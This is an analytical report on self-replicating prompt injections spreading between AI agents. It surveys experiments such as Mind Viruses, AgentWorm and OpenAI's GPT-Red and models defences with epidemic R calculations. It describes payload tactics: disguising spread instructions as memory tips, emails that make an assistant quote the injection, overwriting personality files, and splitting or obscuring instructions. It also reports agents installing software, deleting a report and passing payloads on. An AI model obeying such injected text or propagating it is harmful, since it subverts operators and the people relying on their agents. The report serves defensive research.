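An operator who cannot change the host model can still change the system prompt. *Mind Viruses* tested such changes with the action payloads, using OpenClaw's default personality file as the baseline. In one variation, each agent received one of five invented personalities, including a pirate, a Zen master and a software architect.

The five personalities gave no reliable protection. One agent with a pirate personality installed the software that the payload recommended, saved the payload and promised to pass it on, all in pirate dialect. A personality mainly affects how an agent talks and gives it no reason to reject instructions from a stranger. Agents with an empty personality file were more susceptible than those with the default, so having some instructions probably helps.

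Giving agents coding tasks reduced spread, mostly because infected agents became occupied with their project files and didn't mention the payload to the next agent. The high infection rates for idle agents may therefore overstate the danger to agents with steady work. But the payload stayed in the infected agents' memory, so it might resume spreading in a quieter session.

Telling agents that they were on a social network substantially reduced spread, because it made them more suspicious of messages. The researchers also built a small imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and tried to evolve payloads that could spread through its posts. They failed, partly because unrelated posts diluted the payload. They had moderate success on Gemini 3 Flash, but only when an installation script overwrote the agent's personality file, so the agent did not have to be persuaded to copy anything.

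Their analysis of the real Moltbook is consistent with this. They found about 2,000 posts, by roughly 400 authors, that seemed intended to start something like a self-propagating exploit. In the most prominent case, seven synchronised accounts wrote most of the posts. A few other agents followed the instructions and reposted the message, but activity ended soon after those seven accounts stopped, which suggests that the exploit did not spread beyond the first agents to copy it. Another case, a mock religion, continued briefly after its main promoter stopped, though humans may have helped to spread it.

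### Warnings

The most effective change in *Mind Viruses* was a short paragraph added to the default personality file. It warned the agent that some agents had caught self-spreading ideas, and told it to refuse any request that asked it both to do something and to pass the request on. The action payloads stopped spreading completely. Many warned agents also got the infected agent to clean its own file.

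The researchers then tried to evolve payloads that could overcome the warning, using Haiku and testing more than 150 payloads over 15 generations. The model rewriting the payloads could read the failed conversations. No payload spread beyond one hop. The best one reached a new agent about 5% of the time by presenting its instructions as a practical tip for coping with memory loss. In a few other cases, the target carried out the action but refused to pass the payload on.

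The warning probably worked so well because every successful payload the researchers found depended on an explicit instruction to spread. A payload that concealed this instruction, or a jailbreak that made the agent disregard its system prompt, might do better. The search was also fairly small. *Share-Borne AI Virus* needed thousands of test jobs to find an attack that spread on Luna. A job is not the same as a payload, but a few hundred attempts would have made Luna look much safer than it was.

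Zhang and colleagues found warnings much less effective. They tested three sets of security instructions from the OpenClaw community, each adding to the one before, on four of their models, with 180 trials per set.

| Instructions | Web page | Skill package | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 81% | 59% | 65% |
| General caution | 45% | 65% | 55% | 55% |
| Also treat outside content as data, not instructions | 45% | 75% | 40% | 53% |
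| Also refuse outside requests to change configuration files | 25% | 50% | 35% | 37% |

The increase for skill packages from 65% to 75% could easily be chance, since each figure comes from only 60 trials. The overall decline is clearer, but even the strictest instructions failed more than a third of the time. Zhang and colleagues found that the agent often read the warning and the payload in the same file, gave them equal authority and followed whichever had more specific instructions.

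The two studies differ in too many ways to show why they disagree. The warning in *Mind Viruses* described self-propagation, while the OpenClaw instructions described suspicious sources and forbidden changes. The studies also used different host models, and AgentWorm could use skill packages, which agents tended to trust. Testing the *Mind Viruses* warning against AgentWorm is an obvious next experiment.

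The difference between the two results matters for herd protection. Suppose each agent has five contacts. If an exploit infects 55% of them, R is 2.75, and giving about 64% of agents a warning that makes them completely immune would stop it. AgentWorm's R on the four models would be 3.25 without a warning and 1.85 if every agent had the strictest instructions, so it would still spread.

### Arbitrary variety and targeted immunity

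Both the personalities and the warning changed the default system prompt, but only the warning changed how an agent responded to a request to spread something. Differences in the rest of the prompt don't affect the exploit. An operator could therefore write a different prompt for each of a hundred assistants and still have all of them accept the same payload.

Against these payloads, an operator would gain most by giving every agent the warning or a resistant host model like Sonnet 4.6, and neither protection depends on variety among the agents. The case for a mixture is still that a future payload might defeat the warning or the resistant model.

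A broad warning may also lead agents to refuse legitimate requests to pass instructions on, such as when a manager asks one assistant to send a new report template to the others. An operator would have to check how often this happens.

An agent's software can also make it immune. Zhang and colleagues tested OpenClaw's sandbox, which runs an agent's tools in a temporary container, so changes to the agent's configuration file disappear when the session ends. With the sandbox on, AgentWorm failed on every model and route because it could not save the payload. Blocking unapproved commands prevented the harmful tasks, but agents still saved the payload in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%. None of the 82 public configuration files that Zhang and colleagues could analyse had the sandbox switched on.

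Sandboxing did far more against this exploit than any mix of the five models could have done, even though it would be the same defence for every agent. Its drawback is that an agent may need to save legitimate changes to the same files.

### OpenAI's September 2026 report

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI published *Self-replicating prompt injections exist*, a report on exploits it had found while training its models. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), OpenAI found them in June with GPT-Red, an automated attacker it was using to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI gave the attacker the additional goal of making the target repeat the injection in an output that others could read.

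In the simplest example, an email told the assistant to reply only in Spanish and to quote the whole message, supposedly so that scheduling software could index it. The assistant did both, so its reply carried the same instructions. In another, a false system warning in a dataset led the model to delete a report and copy the attack into a file. In a third, a series of Slack messages gradually drew the model away from its task until it forwarded the injection.

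OpenAI saw no sign of such exploits in real security incidents, and *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) notes that the company observed no effects beyond simulated tool calls. The report shows that automated training can discover these exploits, but it gives no infection rates to compare with the three studies.

It also provides little evidence about whether attacks transfer between models. CBINEWS reports that the attacker and target were both based on GPT-5.4-mini in the email and file examples, and on GPT-5.5 in the Slack example. An attack that one model devises against a copy of itself may or may not work on a model from another company.

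An assistant warned about self-spreading ideas, as in *Mind Viruses*, might not recognise the injection in the email example. Quoting a message in a reply is normal behaviour, and the injection gave an ordinary reason for it without mentioning other agents. Nobody has published a test of whether the warning works in this case.

OpenAI is responding by including self-replication among the attacks it uses to train future models, which builds another form of targeted immunity into the model instead of the system prompt. The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that GPT-Red and a varied group of defending models train together. GPT-Red is rewarded when an attack works, and the defenders are rewarded when they resist and finish their original task. An attacker could use a similar method to prepare for a mixed population, since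 training against many different models should favour attacks that work on more than one.

### Mixed populations

None of these experiments varies the mix of models within one population. AgentWorm's results are for one model at a time, and every simulation in *Share-Borne AI Virus* used the same model throughout. *Mind Viruses* compared models by running separate teams and chains on each. It predicts that a belief would have more trouble surviving intact among more varied agents, but it did not test this.

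The closest evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who passed unfinished work from one model to agents running on others. They used a modified Qwen model to generate records of an agent starting to do something prohibited, then told the recipient to continue. The four recipients caused harm 0% to 5% of the time on normal versions of the 20 tasks, and 40% to 95% of the time after receiving the unsafe work. They caused harm 5 to 45 percentage points more often after receiving the unsafe work than after receiving the same harmful request directly.

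Unsafe behaviour can therefore cross from one model to another without a payload tuned to the recipient. But Wu and colleagues tested only a single handover, so they did not test whether the recipient would pass the behaviour on. They also inserted the record as if it were the recipient's own earlier work, which is probably more persuasive than a message from another agent.

Without an experiment on a mixed population, we can only predict the result from measurements of each model separately. In the AgentWorm trials, agents passed on the exploit 73% of the time, averaged across the five models. With five contacts per agent, an even mix of the models would have an R of about 3.7, compared with 4.8 for Minimax alone and 2.8 for Kimi alone.

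This prediction assumes that the sender's model makes no difference. In AgentWorm, however, an infected agent wrote its own follow-up messages when a target hesitated, so an agent running a more persuasive model might infect targets that would resist an agent running their own model. A resistant agent could also reduce the spread by warning its neighbours, as Sonnet did. The true R could therefore be higher or lower than the average.

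The setup in *Share-Borne AI Virus* would suit the missing experiment. In its large simulations, each assistant infected early on went on to infect 1.3 to 2.1 others. If R0 is 1.5, an even mix of two models would stop an attack with a t below one-third. If R0 is 2.1, stopping the attack would take three models and a t below about 0.2. The researchers already have instructions tuned to four models. They could assign two of those models to different assistants in the same simulation and release the attack tuned to each model separately, then both together.

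## Different filters and randomised prompts

An operator can also put a filter around the host model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, lists three places where a classifier can check for attacks: the model's input text, its output text, and its internal activations. A payload must then pass the filter and succeed on the model. If it passes the filter with probability m and the model follows it with probability s, each contact causes an infection with probability m·s, and R falls from k·s to k·m·s.

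A trained classifier normally gives the same text the same score, so m is usually close to 0 or 1 for an exact copy of a payload. A filter that misses 20% of payloads therefore stops four in five and leaves the R of the fifth unchanged, rather than reducing every payload's R by 80%.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) found no sign that the payloads a filter misses are mostly ones that would have failed on the model anyway. Attacks that two production detectors missed succeeded 39% to 44% of the time, compared with 37% to 46% for attacks they caught. Multiplying the average miss rate by the average success rate is therefore a reasonable way to estimate how often an attack gets past the filter and succeeds, at least for these detectors. But the detectors were no better at catching attacks that succeeded than attacks that failed, and they missed 53% to 68% of those that succeeded.

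A filter cannot stop a payload that takes another route. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) tested attacks on agents' memory and found that an input filter had no effect in 360 runs because the attack never passed through it. A small language model that checked documents as the agent retrieved them was in the right position but still classified none of the 360 as malicious.

### Splitting and stacking

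Suppose an operator has two filters, A and B. The operator can split them, giving A to half the agents and B to the other half, or stack them, putting both in front of every agent and blocking any text that either filter flags.

Write a and b for the probabilities that a given payload passes A and B. Under splitting, the average probability of passing is (a + b)/2. Under stacking, the payload has to pass both filters, and the probability of that cannot be higher than the probability of passing either one alone. So

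chance of passing both ≤ the smaller of a and b ≤ (a + b)/2

Stacking therefore never gives a payload a higher R than splitting does, however much the filters' misses overlap.

For example, suppose a payload has an R0 of 4 and passes filter A but not filter B. If the operator gives A to half the agents and B to the other half, half the agents are vulnerable and R is 2. If every agent runs both filters, R is 0. A payload that passes both filters has an R of 4 either way, so the operator loses nothing by giving every agent both.

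An operator can run several filters on the same agent because each one only has to block a text. But normally only one host model decides what an agent does, so to use different models the operator has to give them to different agents.

Splitting systems among different filters can let more payloads spread than using a single filter everywhere. The table assumes that each filter independently misses 20% of payloads and that every payload has an R0 of 4 if no filter stops it.

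| Arrangement | Payloads that can spread | R of those payloads |
|---|---|---|
| A on every agent | 20% | 4 |
| A on half, B on half | 36% | 4 for those that pass both filters (4%), 2 for those that pass one (32%) |
| A and B on every agent | 4% | 4 |

With splitting, more payloads can start an outbreak, but most of those outbreaks can reach only half the agents. If R0 were 1.8, a payload that passed only one filter would have an R of 0.9 in the split population and would die out. Splitting would then stop as many payloads from spreading as stacking would, and each agent would need only one filter.

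Stacking requires more processing because every text goes through both filters. Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, put the time per input at 100 to 500 milliseconds for detectors based on large language models and 30 to 100 milliseconds for smaller ones. The delay can be small relative to the length of a whole task. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* combined four defences: signed messages between agents, checks on text passing from one agent to another, limits on each agent's privileges, and detection of unusual behaviour. Together they reduced the success rate of injections from 31.2% to 4.2% and added 225 milliseconds to a 4.8-second task in which six agents exchanged fifteen messages.

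A stack also blocks harmless text more often. If the operator makes both filters less sensitive to compensate, a and b rise, and stacking may lose some of its advantage. The inequality above holds only if the filters have the same settings in both arrangements.

### How often filters miss the same attacks

How much a second filter adds depends on how often it misses what the first one missed. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the joint miss rate of two filters that examine the same input:

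joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. The second term is the covariance from Littlewood and Miller's formula, written in terms of the correlation. If each filter misses 20%, the joint rate is 4% + 16% × ρ:

| Correlation ρ | Both filters miss | Chance that B misses what A missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% |
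| 0.43 | 11% | 54% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% |

The middle value comes from the most detailed recent measurement. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested filters that examine an agent's proposed actions before it carries them out, using 560 actions they should block. One filter was a set of 174 fixed rules, each searching for a text pattern. The others were language models acting as judges.

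The rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions and one judge missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, 1.4% of the actions would have got past both, and 1.3% did. With two judges that each missed 10.5%, independent errors would have let 1.1% past both, but 5.2% got through, nearly five times as many.

Some judges referred doubtful actions to a human instead of blocking them. If these referrals count as misses, the median correlation was 0.43 between pairs of judges and 0.01 between the rules and a judge. Under this count, three judges from one company all missed the same 32 actions. A fourth judge from another company would have caught 13 of these, and the rules would have caught 28.

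Choosing judges from different companies helped little. Yang converts joint miss rates into an equivalent number of independent filters. Two filters that each miss 10% of actions count as two if both miss the same 1%, and as one if they always miss the same actions. Pairs of judges from the same company counted as 1.22 to 1.32 filters, and pairs that included a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek counted as 1.26 to 1.34. The rules combined with one judge counted as 1.86 to 2.09 filters.

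Not every set of rules is worth adding. The rules missed 53% of actions involving cloud services, which they did not target. Yang also tried adding cloud rules, which reduced the rule filter's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But when stacked with any three of the judges, the new rules caught nothing more than the old ones, because the judges had already caught those actions. Every filter missed most of the risky shell commands in a collection from another research team, and the rules' misses overlapped more with the judges'.

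Yang's filters examined actions, but an operator who wants to keep a payload from reaching the model needs filters that recognise hostile text. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WAInjectBench*, tested five such filters on 991 hostile passages written for agents that browse the web. The best filter caught 27.7% of the passages, the next two caught 18.2% and 9.3%, and the other two caught none. All five together caught 30.8%, but would have caught about 46% if their misses had been independent.

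Most of the overlap came from a few kinds of attack that almost no detector could recognise. Some passages contained no explicit instruction, and others obscured the instruction with surrounding text. These made up 606 of the 991 passages, and the stack caught only about 20 of them. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the detectors' reliance on explicit instructions as a cue.

The detectors complemented each other better on attacks they could sometimes recognise. Among 31 hostile emails and messages, one detector caught 17, another caught 12 and the stack caught 22, which is about what we would expect if their misses were independent. The sample is small, but the result fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation of coincident failure, in which filters miss the same inputs because some inputs are hard for all of them. *Send a SCOUT First* (2026) found a similar pattern with other detectors. Their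 errors differed, but the misses were most concentrated in one category of well-hidden attacks.

The detectors' false alarms hardly overlapped. Their individual rates add up to 1.71% of harmless passages, and the stack of all five flagged 1.70%. The stack therefore kept nearly all of the detectors' false alarms but caught only slightly more attacks than the best single detector. The detectors may miss the same attacks because those attacks lack a cue that all five depend on, while each may be triggered by different features of harmless text.

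Low false-alarm rates can still add up when an agent reads a lot of text. On comments and issue reports, the stack flagged 2.5% of harmless passages. An average page contained 6.7 passages, so Liu and colleagues estimate that the stack would flag about 15% of harmless pages. When they blocked a passage only if most detectors flagged it, the false alarms disappeared, but the stack caught only 6% of attacks.

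Alotaibi and Ahmed found that measuring safeguards separately can be a poor guide to how they perform together. They combined seven safeguards against jailbreaks on an older open model. Based on the separate measurements, the stack was expected to refuse 60% of harmless requests, but it refused 83%. More attacks also got through than estimated in every comparison precise enough to tell.

Filters also miss many more attacks when attackers adapt their texts to them, as both Liu's team and Alotaibi and Ahmed found. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises operators not to rely on detection alone, and to limit an agent's tools and actions with fixed rules that no text can override.

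### Randomising the structure of the prompt

Operators can vary how their prompts mark the boundary between instructions and outside text. Unlike an agent's invented personality, this marking affects whether some payloads work.

For example, an operator might put outside text between curly brackets and tell the model to ignore any instructions inside them. An attacker who knows this can begin the payload with a closing bracket, so that the rest looks like part of the operator's instructions.

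Wang and colleagues proposed a defence called polymorphic prompt assembling. For each request, the software chooses a pair of separators at random from a list of 84, puts the outside text between them and tells the model which pair it has used. An attacker may know the whole list but not which pair the next agent will use.

Suppose the list has n pairs, and a payload that guesses the right pair always succeeds. Let q be the probability that it succeeds despite a wrong guess. Its overall chance of success is

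1/n + (1 − 1/n) × q

With 100 pairs and a q of 5%, this is 5.95%. With 1,000 pairs and a q of 1%, it is 1.1%.

The formula has the same form as the one for a mix of M equally common models, with n in place of M and q in place of t. Adding separators reduces the first term, as adding models did, but does not change q. Unlike extra models, extra separators add almost no overhead. Wang and colleagues measured a delay of 0.06 milliseconds per request, so an operator can have hundreds of prompt variants but only a few foundation models.

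### The comparison with memory layout

Forrest and colleagues' randomised memory layouts also protect ordinary software by making the attacker guess a detail that varies between copies. A wrong guess usually makes the attack fail, because the processor jumps to exactly the address it receives. The program may also crash, which can alert the operator. A language model, however, can follow a payload with the wrong separator, because it responds to the meaning of the text as well as its structure. In the formula above, q is therefore close to zero for many memory attacks but can be large for prompts.

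Both defences also weaken if the secret leaks. With a fixed list, an attacker who learns a separator can reuse it whenever the software selects it. An attacker who knows the list could perhaps put many closing separators into one payload. Dorzhiev and Liu (2026), in *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, addressed this by generating a new pair of separators for every request, each containing 24 unpredictable characters.

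They tested one payload that tries to make the model reveal its separators. The model revealed them in 47% of runs with the fixed list and in none with newly generated separators. Another payload directly asked the model to repeat its separators, and the model did so every time under both methods. But a separator generated for one request is useless for the next, so a payload that spreads unchanged would gain nothing from the leak.

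### What randomised prompts stop

Wang and colleagues tested their defence with 1,200 attacks of twelve types, trying each attack five times on each of four models. The agent's task was to summarise a text, and an attack succeeded if the model followed the attacker's instruction instead. The table gives success rates with the defence in place.

| Type of attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
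|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special characters that change how the model reads the prompt | 0.4% | 1.4% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| False sign that the task is complete | 4.8% | 5.8% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| Request to ignore earlier instructions | 2.2% | 4.4% | 25.2% | 5.8% |
| Role play | 3.4% | 2.4% | 33.4% | 10.0% |
| All twelve types | 1.8% | 1.9% | 8.2% | 4.3% |

Attacks on the structure of the prompt rarely worked on any of the models. Role play and requests to ignore earlier instructions worked much more often on Llama, probably because they rely on persuading the model, so the attacker does not need to know where the boundary is. If a role-play payload also copied itself reliably and each infected agent reached five others, its R would be about 1.7 among agents on Llama, compared with 0.02 for the special-character attacks.

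These results don't show how much of the protection came from randomisation. Wang and colleagues do not report how often the same attacks worked without the defence, so some may never have worked on these models. The wording of the instructions also made a large difference. In a separate test on GPT-3.5, the researchers used the same list of separators with five versions of the instructions. Attacks succeeded 21% of the time with the best version and 95% with the worst, where random separators gave almost no protection.

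Long separators with explicit labels such as "BEGIN" worked best, while those made of emoji never reduced the attack success rate below 10%. A single well-designed separator might therefore provide much of the benefit without randomisation, but neither study tested this.

Dorzhiev and Liu compared the fixed list with new separators for each request, running one payload 100 times under each method. The payload replaced letters with digits and used an urgent tone. With new separators, its success rate fell from 88% to 38% on Llama 3.3 and from 45% to 38% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, though the second drop could easily be chance.

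As they describe it, this payload contains no guess at the separator, so unpredictability probably doesn't explain the improvement on Llama. The new separators were long and labelled, so they may simply have marked the boundary more clearly. The success rate of another payload, which splits its instruction into several parts, fell from 87% to 13% on Llama. Dorzhiev and Liu ran it only 30 times under each method, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

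Neither study tested whether a payload would spread from one agent to another, and both used agents with a simple task and no tools. Some payloads avoid the operator's separators by imitating the model's own conversation markers, which the developer fixed in training and the operator cannot randomise. A payload like AgentWorm needs to get past the separators only once, because it copies itself into the agent's operating rules, where no separator marks it as outside text.

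## When a mixed population is no safer

A firm can run its agents on eight foundation models and still be almost as exposed as if it ran one. This happens if an exploit attacks software that all the agents share, if agents mostly read messages from others on the same model, or if the added models are much easier to infect than the one they replace.

### Software that every model uses

Agents on different models may run on the same framework, install skills from the same marketplace and reach their tools through the same protocol. An exploit that attacks one of these parts works whichever model the agent runs on, so its transfer fraction between models is 1. With a t of 1, the earlier formula for M equally common models gives R = R0, however large M is. What limits the exploit is the share u of agents that use the vulnerable part:

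R = R0 × u

AgentWorm's skill packages came close to this case, since they succeeded about 90% of the time on four of the five host models.

One of the most widely shared parts is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic created for connecting agents to tools and data. Developers usually build on its official software kits, available for Python, TypeScript, Java, Rust and other languages. In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* disclosed a weakness common to these kits.

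An agent often reaches a tool through a small helper program, called a server, on the same computer. The kit starts the server by running a command from a settings file. OX Security found that the kit runs whatever command is there, even if it does not start a server. The kit then reports an error, but the command has already run. This is harmless when the developer wrote the command, but dangerous when an application lets outsiders change the settings.

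OX Security says the weakness affects more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 servers open to the internet and up to 200,000 installations. Its researchers ran commands on six live platforms and planted a malicious test package in nine of eleven marketplaces for MCP servers. These are the company's own figures, and it sells protection against the weakness. Downloads also greatly overstate the number of agents, because one developer may download a kit many times. The list of affected coding tools is more informative here, because it includes both Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. A firm that used both to have two models would have had the same weakness in each.

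This was a conventional software flaw, in which a program runs commands from an untrusted source without checking them. Only one of the four kinds of attack that OX describes began with a prompt injection. Hostile text from a website led the coding tool Windsurf to add a command to its own settings file, and the command then ran without any further action by the user. A different model might have ignored the text, but the other three kinds of attack did not depend on a model following malicious instructions.

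According to OX, Anthropic replied that the behaviour was intended and a secure default, and that developers were responsible for checking what they passed to it. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* quotes OX's answer that "Developers are not security engineers" and cannot each be expected to find the problem. Model Context Protocol's own guidance, *Security Best Practices*, addresses the problem by requiring an application that installs local servers with one click to show the user the exact command and get approval before running it. OX and Anthropic disagree about who should guard against the behaviour, but they agree that the kits behave this way, which is enough to make the behaviour a shared component.

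According to a summary of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project's security policy, many MCP flaws come from patterns that several kits implement in the same way, even though the kits are separate programs in different languages, which might have given some protection. When someone reports a flaw in one kit, its maintainers therefore check whether the others have it too.

Fred Schneider and Kenneth Birman anticipated this problem in a workshop they ran for the US Air Force in 2007. The Air Force was about to require nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers and wanted to know the risks. The workshop report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), describes any successful standard as a form of monoculture, because every product that follows it offers attackers the same interface. Randomising each program's internals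 does not help if the attacker uses the interface as its designers intended.

An operator can vary the framework as well as the model, and the benefit depends on how the two are combined. Suppose there are four models and four frameworks, all equally common, and an exploit needs one particular model and one particular framework. If the operator assigns them independently, a sixteenth of the agents have both. If each model comes with its own framework, as is often true of model developers' own coding tools, a quarter of the agents have both. Either way, an exploit that needs only the framework works on a quarter of the agents, and an exploit of a protocol that all four frameworks use works on every agent.

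Agents can also share a source of information. Wang and Saxena gave the same fake headline to trading agents on GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and all three sold their entire position. In a simulated market with 400 agents that made decisions in this way, the headline caused a crash in every run. Using models from three suppliers gave no protection, and R is irrelevant to this kind of failure because the agents did not infect one another. Automatic halts and strict loss limits outside the model prevented the crashes.

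### How many models a population really has

Even when an exploit depends on the model, a population may have less variety than its list of models suggests. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a blog on technology policy, points out that attackers prefer to target common software and that infections spread through it faster.

These two effects can be combined. Suppose attackers choose model j as often as its share of the population, x_j, and that each payload works only on its target. A payload for model j then has a reproduction number of R0·x_j, and the average over all payloads is

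R0 × (x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + …)

If M models are equally common, the sum in brackets is 1/M. If their shares are unequal, dividing 1 by the sum gives the number of equally common models that would have the same average R. In the earlier example of ten models, where one ran 55% of the agents and the others 5% each, the sum is 0.325, so the ten models are equivalent to about three equally common ones. With an R0 of 4, the average R is 1.3, rather than the 0.4 calculated earlier.

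During the argument over Windows, Bradner (2004) accepted that a firm with ten unrelated operating systems would have only about a tenth of its machines at risk from any one flaw, but he thought this was irrelevant because finding more than three would be next to impossible. Developers have more than three language models to choose from, but they may still converge on a few. Wang and Saxena report that builders of trading agents copy a small number of published designs, which share models and news feeds. The most widely used academic design has more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, the site where developers share code, although a star is more like a bookmark than an installation. The brokerage Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts traded by agents by September 2026. These numbers show that the populations are large, but not how many agents run each model.

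Attackers who release payloads on the open web will probably target the models that are most popular overall, regardless of the mix a particular operator uses. An operator with an even mix of eight models may therefore find that most payloads target two of them. Choosing less popular models would reduce the number of attacks, but this advantage disappears if many operators do the same.

### Agents that talk mostly to their own kind

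The formula for a mixed population assumes random contact. Suppose instead that a fraction a of each agent's contacts are always with agents on the same model, and that the remaining 1 − a are random. Some of the random contacts also happen to be with the same model, a fraction 1/M of them if there are M equally common models. The total share of contacts within the same model is a + (1 − a)/M. If payloads do not transfer at all,

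R = R0 × [a + (1 − a)/M]

With an R0 of 4 and eight models, R is 0.5 when contact is random and 2.25 when a is 0.5. A payload that dies out under random contact can therefore spread when the pattern of contact changes, even if the agents and their models stay the same.

Rearranging the expression in brackets gives 1/M + a(1 − 1/M), the earlier formula for partial transfer with a in place of t. Clustering therefore raises R by the same amount as an equal transfer fraction would, and the earlier table applies to both. If a is above 1/R0, or 25% in this example, no number of models will stop the payload. With eight models, stopping it requires a below one-seventh.

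However, a payload that transfers can reach agents on every model, while one that depends on clustering stays on the model it was made for. In a population of 800 agents with an a of 0.5 and no transfer, a large outbreak would infect about 85 of the 100 agents on the target model and none of the others. Under random contact, the expected number of infected agents is two, while in a uniform population 98% would be infected.

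When there is both clustering and transfer, the short formula no longer applies, because agents on different models have different chances of passing the payload back to the target model. The next-generation matrix accounts for these differences. For eight models, an R0 of 4 and a t of 0.1, R rises from 0.85 under random contact to 2.27 when a is 0.5. Most of the growth still happens within the target model, but some infections spread to the other seven.

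Organisations create these clusters in the ordinary course of buying software. Reid and colleagues describe how business units tend to automate their work independently. A customer service department, for example, might have one agent to sort requests, another to solve technical problems and a third to handle complaints, all passing cases to one another. Running all three on one model is cheaper for the department because its staff write only one set of prompts and deal with one supplier. If the finance and personnel departments do the same with other suppliers, the firm's records will show a healthy mix of models, although most messages still pass between agents on the same one.

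An economy can have a mixed population of models even if every firm standardises on one. An agent probably exchanges most of its messages with other agents in its own firm, which all run the same model, so a payload that gets in can infect nearly all of them. The variety between firms limits how many firms one payload can damage, which matters more to an insurer or a regulator than to the firm that was hit.

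Clusters do have the advantage of few links to the outside. Departments still need to communicate. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a personnel agent that processes a new employee has to coordinate with the agents that set up computer access and payroll. But an operator can inspect the few messages between departments more carefully than all the messages within them, or cut the links during an outbreak. Either measure protects the other departments even against a payload that works on every model.

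An operator can measure clustering from message logs. If 30% of messages go between agents on the same model, and there are eight equally common models and exploits don't transfer between them, R is 30% of R0, or 1.2 when R0 is 4. To reduce R, the operator would have to mix models within each department, ideally so that agents in regular contact run on different ones, as in the colouring method for computer networks. This gives up much of the convenience that led the department to choose one model.

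### Adding weaker models

Suppose each infected agent reaches five others, and a firm runs all its agents on a model on which a certain payload works 10% of the time. Each infected agent then infects 0.5 others on average (R = 0.5), so outbreaks stay small. If the firm moves half its agents to a model on which the payload works 80% of the time, the average success rate rises to 45% and R to 2.25, so the payload can cause an epidemic even though the population is more diverse.

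The agents that stay on the strong model also become less safe, because those on the weak model keep exposing them to the payload. Under the earlier assumptions about the size of an outbreak, the payload eventually infects about 90% of the agents on the weak model and 25% of those on the strong one. If all the agents ran on the strong model, hardly any would encounter the payload.

A short proof shows when such a mix cannot help against any payload. Call the strongest model 1, and suppose that every payload is at least as likely to succeed on each of the other models as on model 1. Then s₂, s₃ and so on are all at least as large as s₁, and since the shares x add up to 1,

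k × (x₁s₁ + x₂s₂ + x₃s₃ + …) ≥ k × (x₁s₁ + x₂s₁ + x₃s₁ + …) = k·s₁

The left side is R for the mix, and the right side is R for a population that runs only the strongest model. The inequality holds for each payload separately, so it still holds when an attacker has many payloads. Clustering doesn't make the mix safer than the strongest model alone either, because an infected agent infects each agent it reaches with a probability of at least s₁, whatever model that agent runs on. Each infection therefore still causes at least k·s₁ more.

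In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) reached a similar conclusion about computer networks. He had co-written the 2003 paper against the Windows monoculture, but now considered its argument flawed. He wrote that a single operating system locked down by experts is far more secure than two configured by less expert staff. He also thought that a network is only about as secure as its weakest part, and that two systems provide little more diversity than one, compared with the hundreds of potato varieties in South America.

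His last point is too strong for a spreading exploit. A second model with no shared weaknesses halves R, which is enough to stop any payload with an R0 below 2. His point about the weakest part also applies better to an attacker who needs only one way in than to an exploit that has to keep spreading, because a few weak agents among many strong ones may not raise R above 1. In the example above, up to a seventh of the agents could run on the weak model without the payload spreading.

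### If the strongest model fails

The proof depends on perfect nesting, but the transfer tests found only a tendency toward it, with many exceptions. An attacker may find a payload that depends on a peculiarity of the strongest model. Diversity is meant to protect against such payloads, and past success rates cannot rule them out because those rates cover only known payloads.

To see how much protection a mixed population gives, let A be the strong model and B the weak one. An ordinary payload succeeds 10% of the time on A and 80% on B, as before. A second, surprise payload succeeds 90% of the time on A and never on B. The table gives R for each payload when an infected agent reaches five others and when it reaches two.

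| Population | Ordinary, 5 contacts | Surprise, 5 contacts | Ordinary, 2 contacts | Surprise, 2 contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Half on A, half on B | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| All on B | 4.0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 |

With five contacts, the mix stops neither payload. The surprise would infect about 43% of the mixed population, compared with about 99% of a population on A. But the ordinary payload, which would die out in a population on A, would infect about 57% of the mixed one. If every payload that can spread does so, the mix reduces total infections only if surprises are at least as common as ordinary payloads. That is unlikely, because a model that attackers broke so often would not have a reputation as the strongest.

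An operator might still choose the mix to avoid the worst case. Losing half the agents several times may be better than losing all of them once, if the firm can work with half but not with none.

With two contacts, the mix is clearly better because it stops both payloads, while each uniform population stops only one. In this example, then, diversity helps only when contact is limited. Contact also matters if the operator uses the most resistant model everywhere. Using published injection rates, Wang and Saxena calculate that one compromised agent can start an outbreak in a channel with ten readers, even if all of them run on the most resistant frontier model in one benchmark.

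The best partner for a strong model is another strong model with different weaknesses. If B also resisted ordinary payloads 90% of the time, the mix would have the same R of 0.5 against them as a population running only A, so adding B would not weaken protection against ordinary payloads. The operator would have to accept surprises on B as well as on A, but each would be confined to half the agents. It is hard to tell in advance whether two strong models have different weaknesses, partly because few payloads work on either model, which leaves little to compare in a test.

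### More ways in

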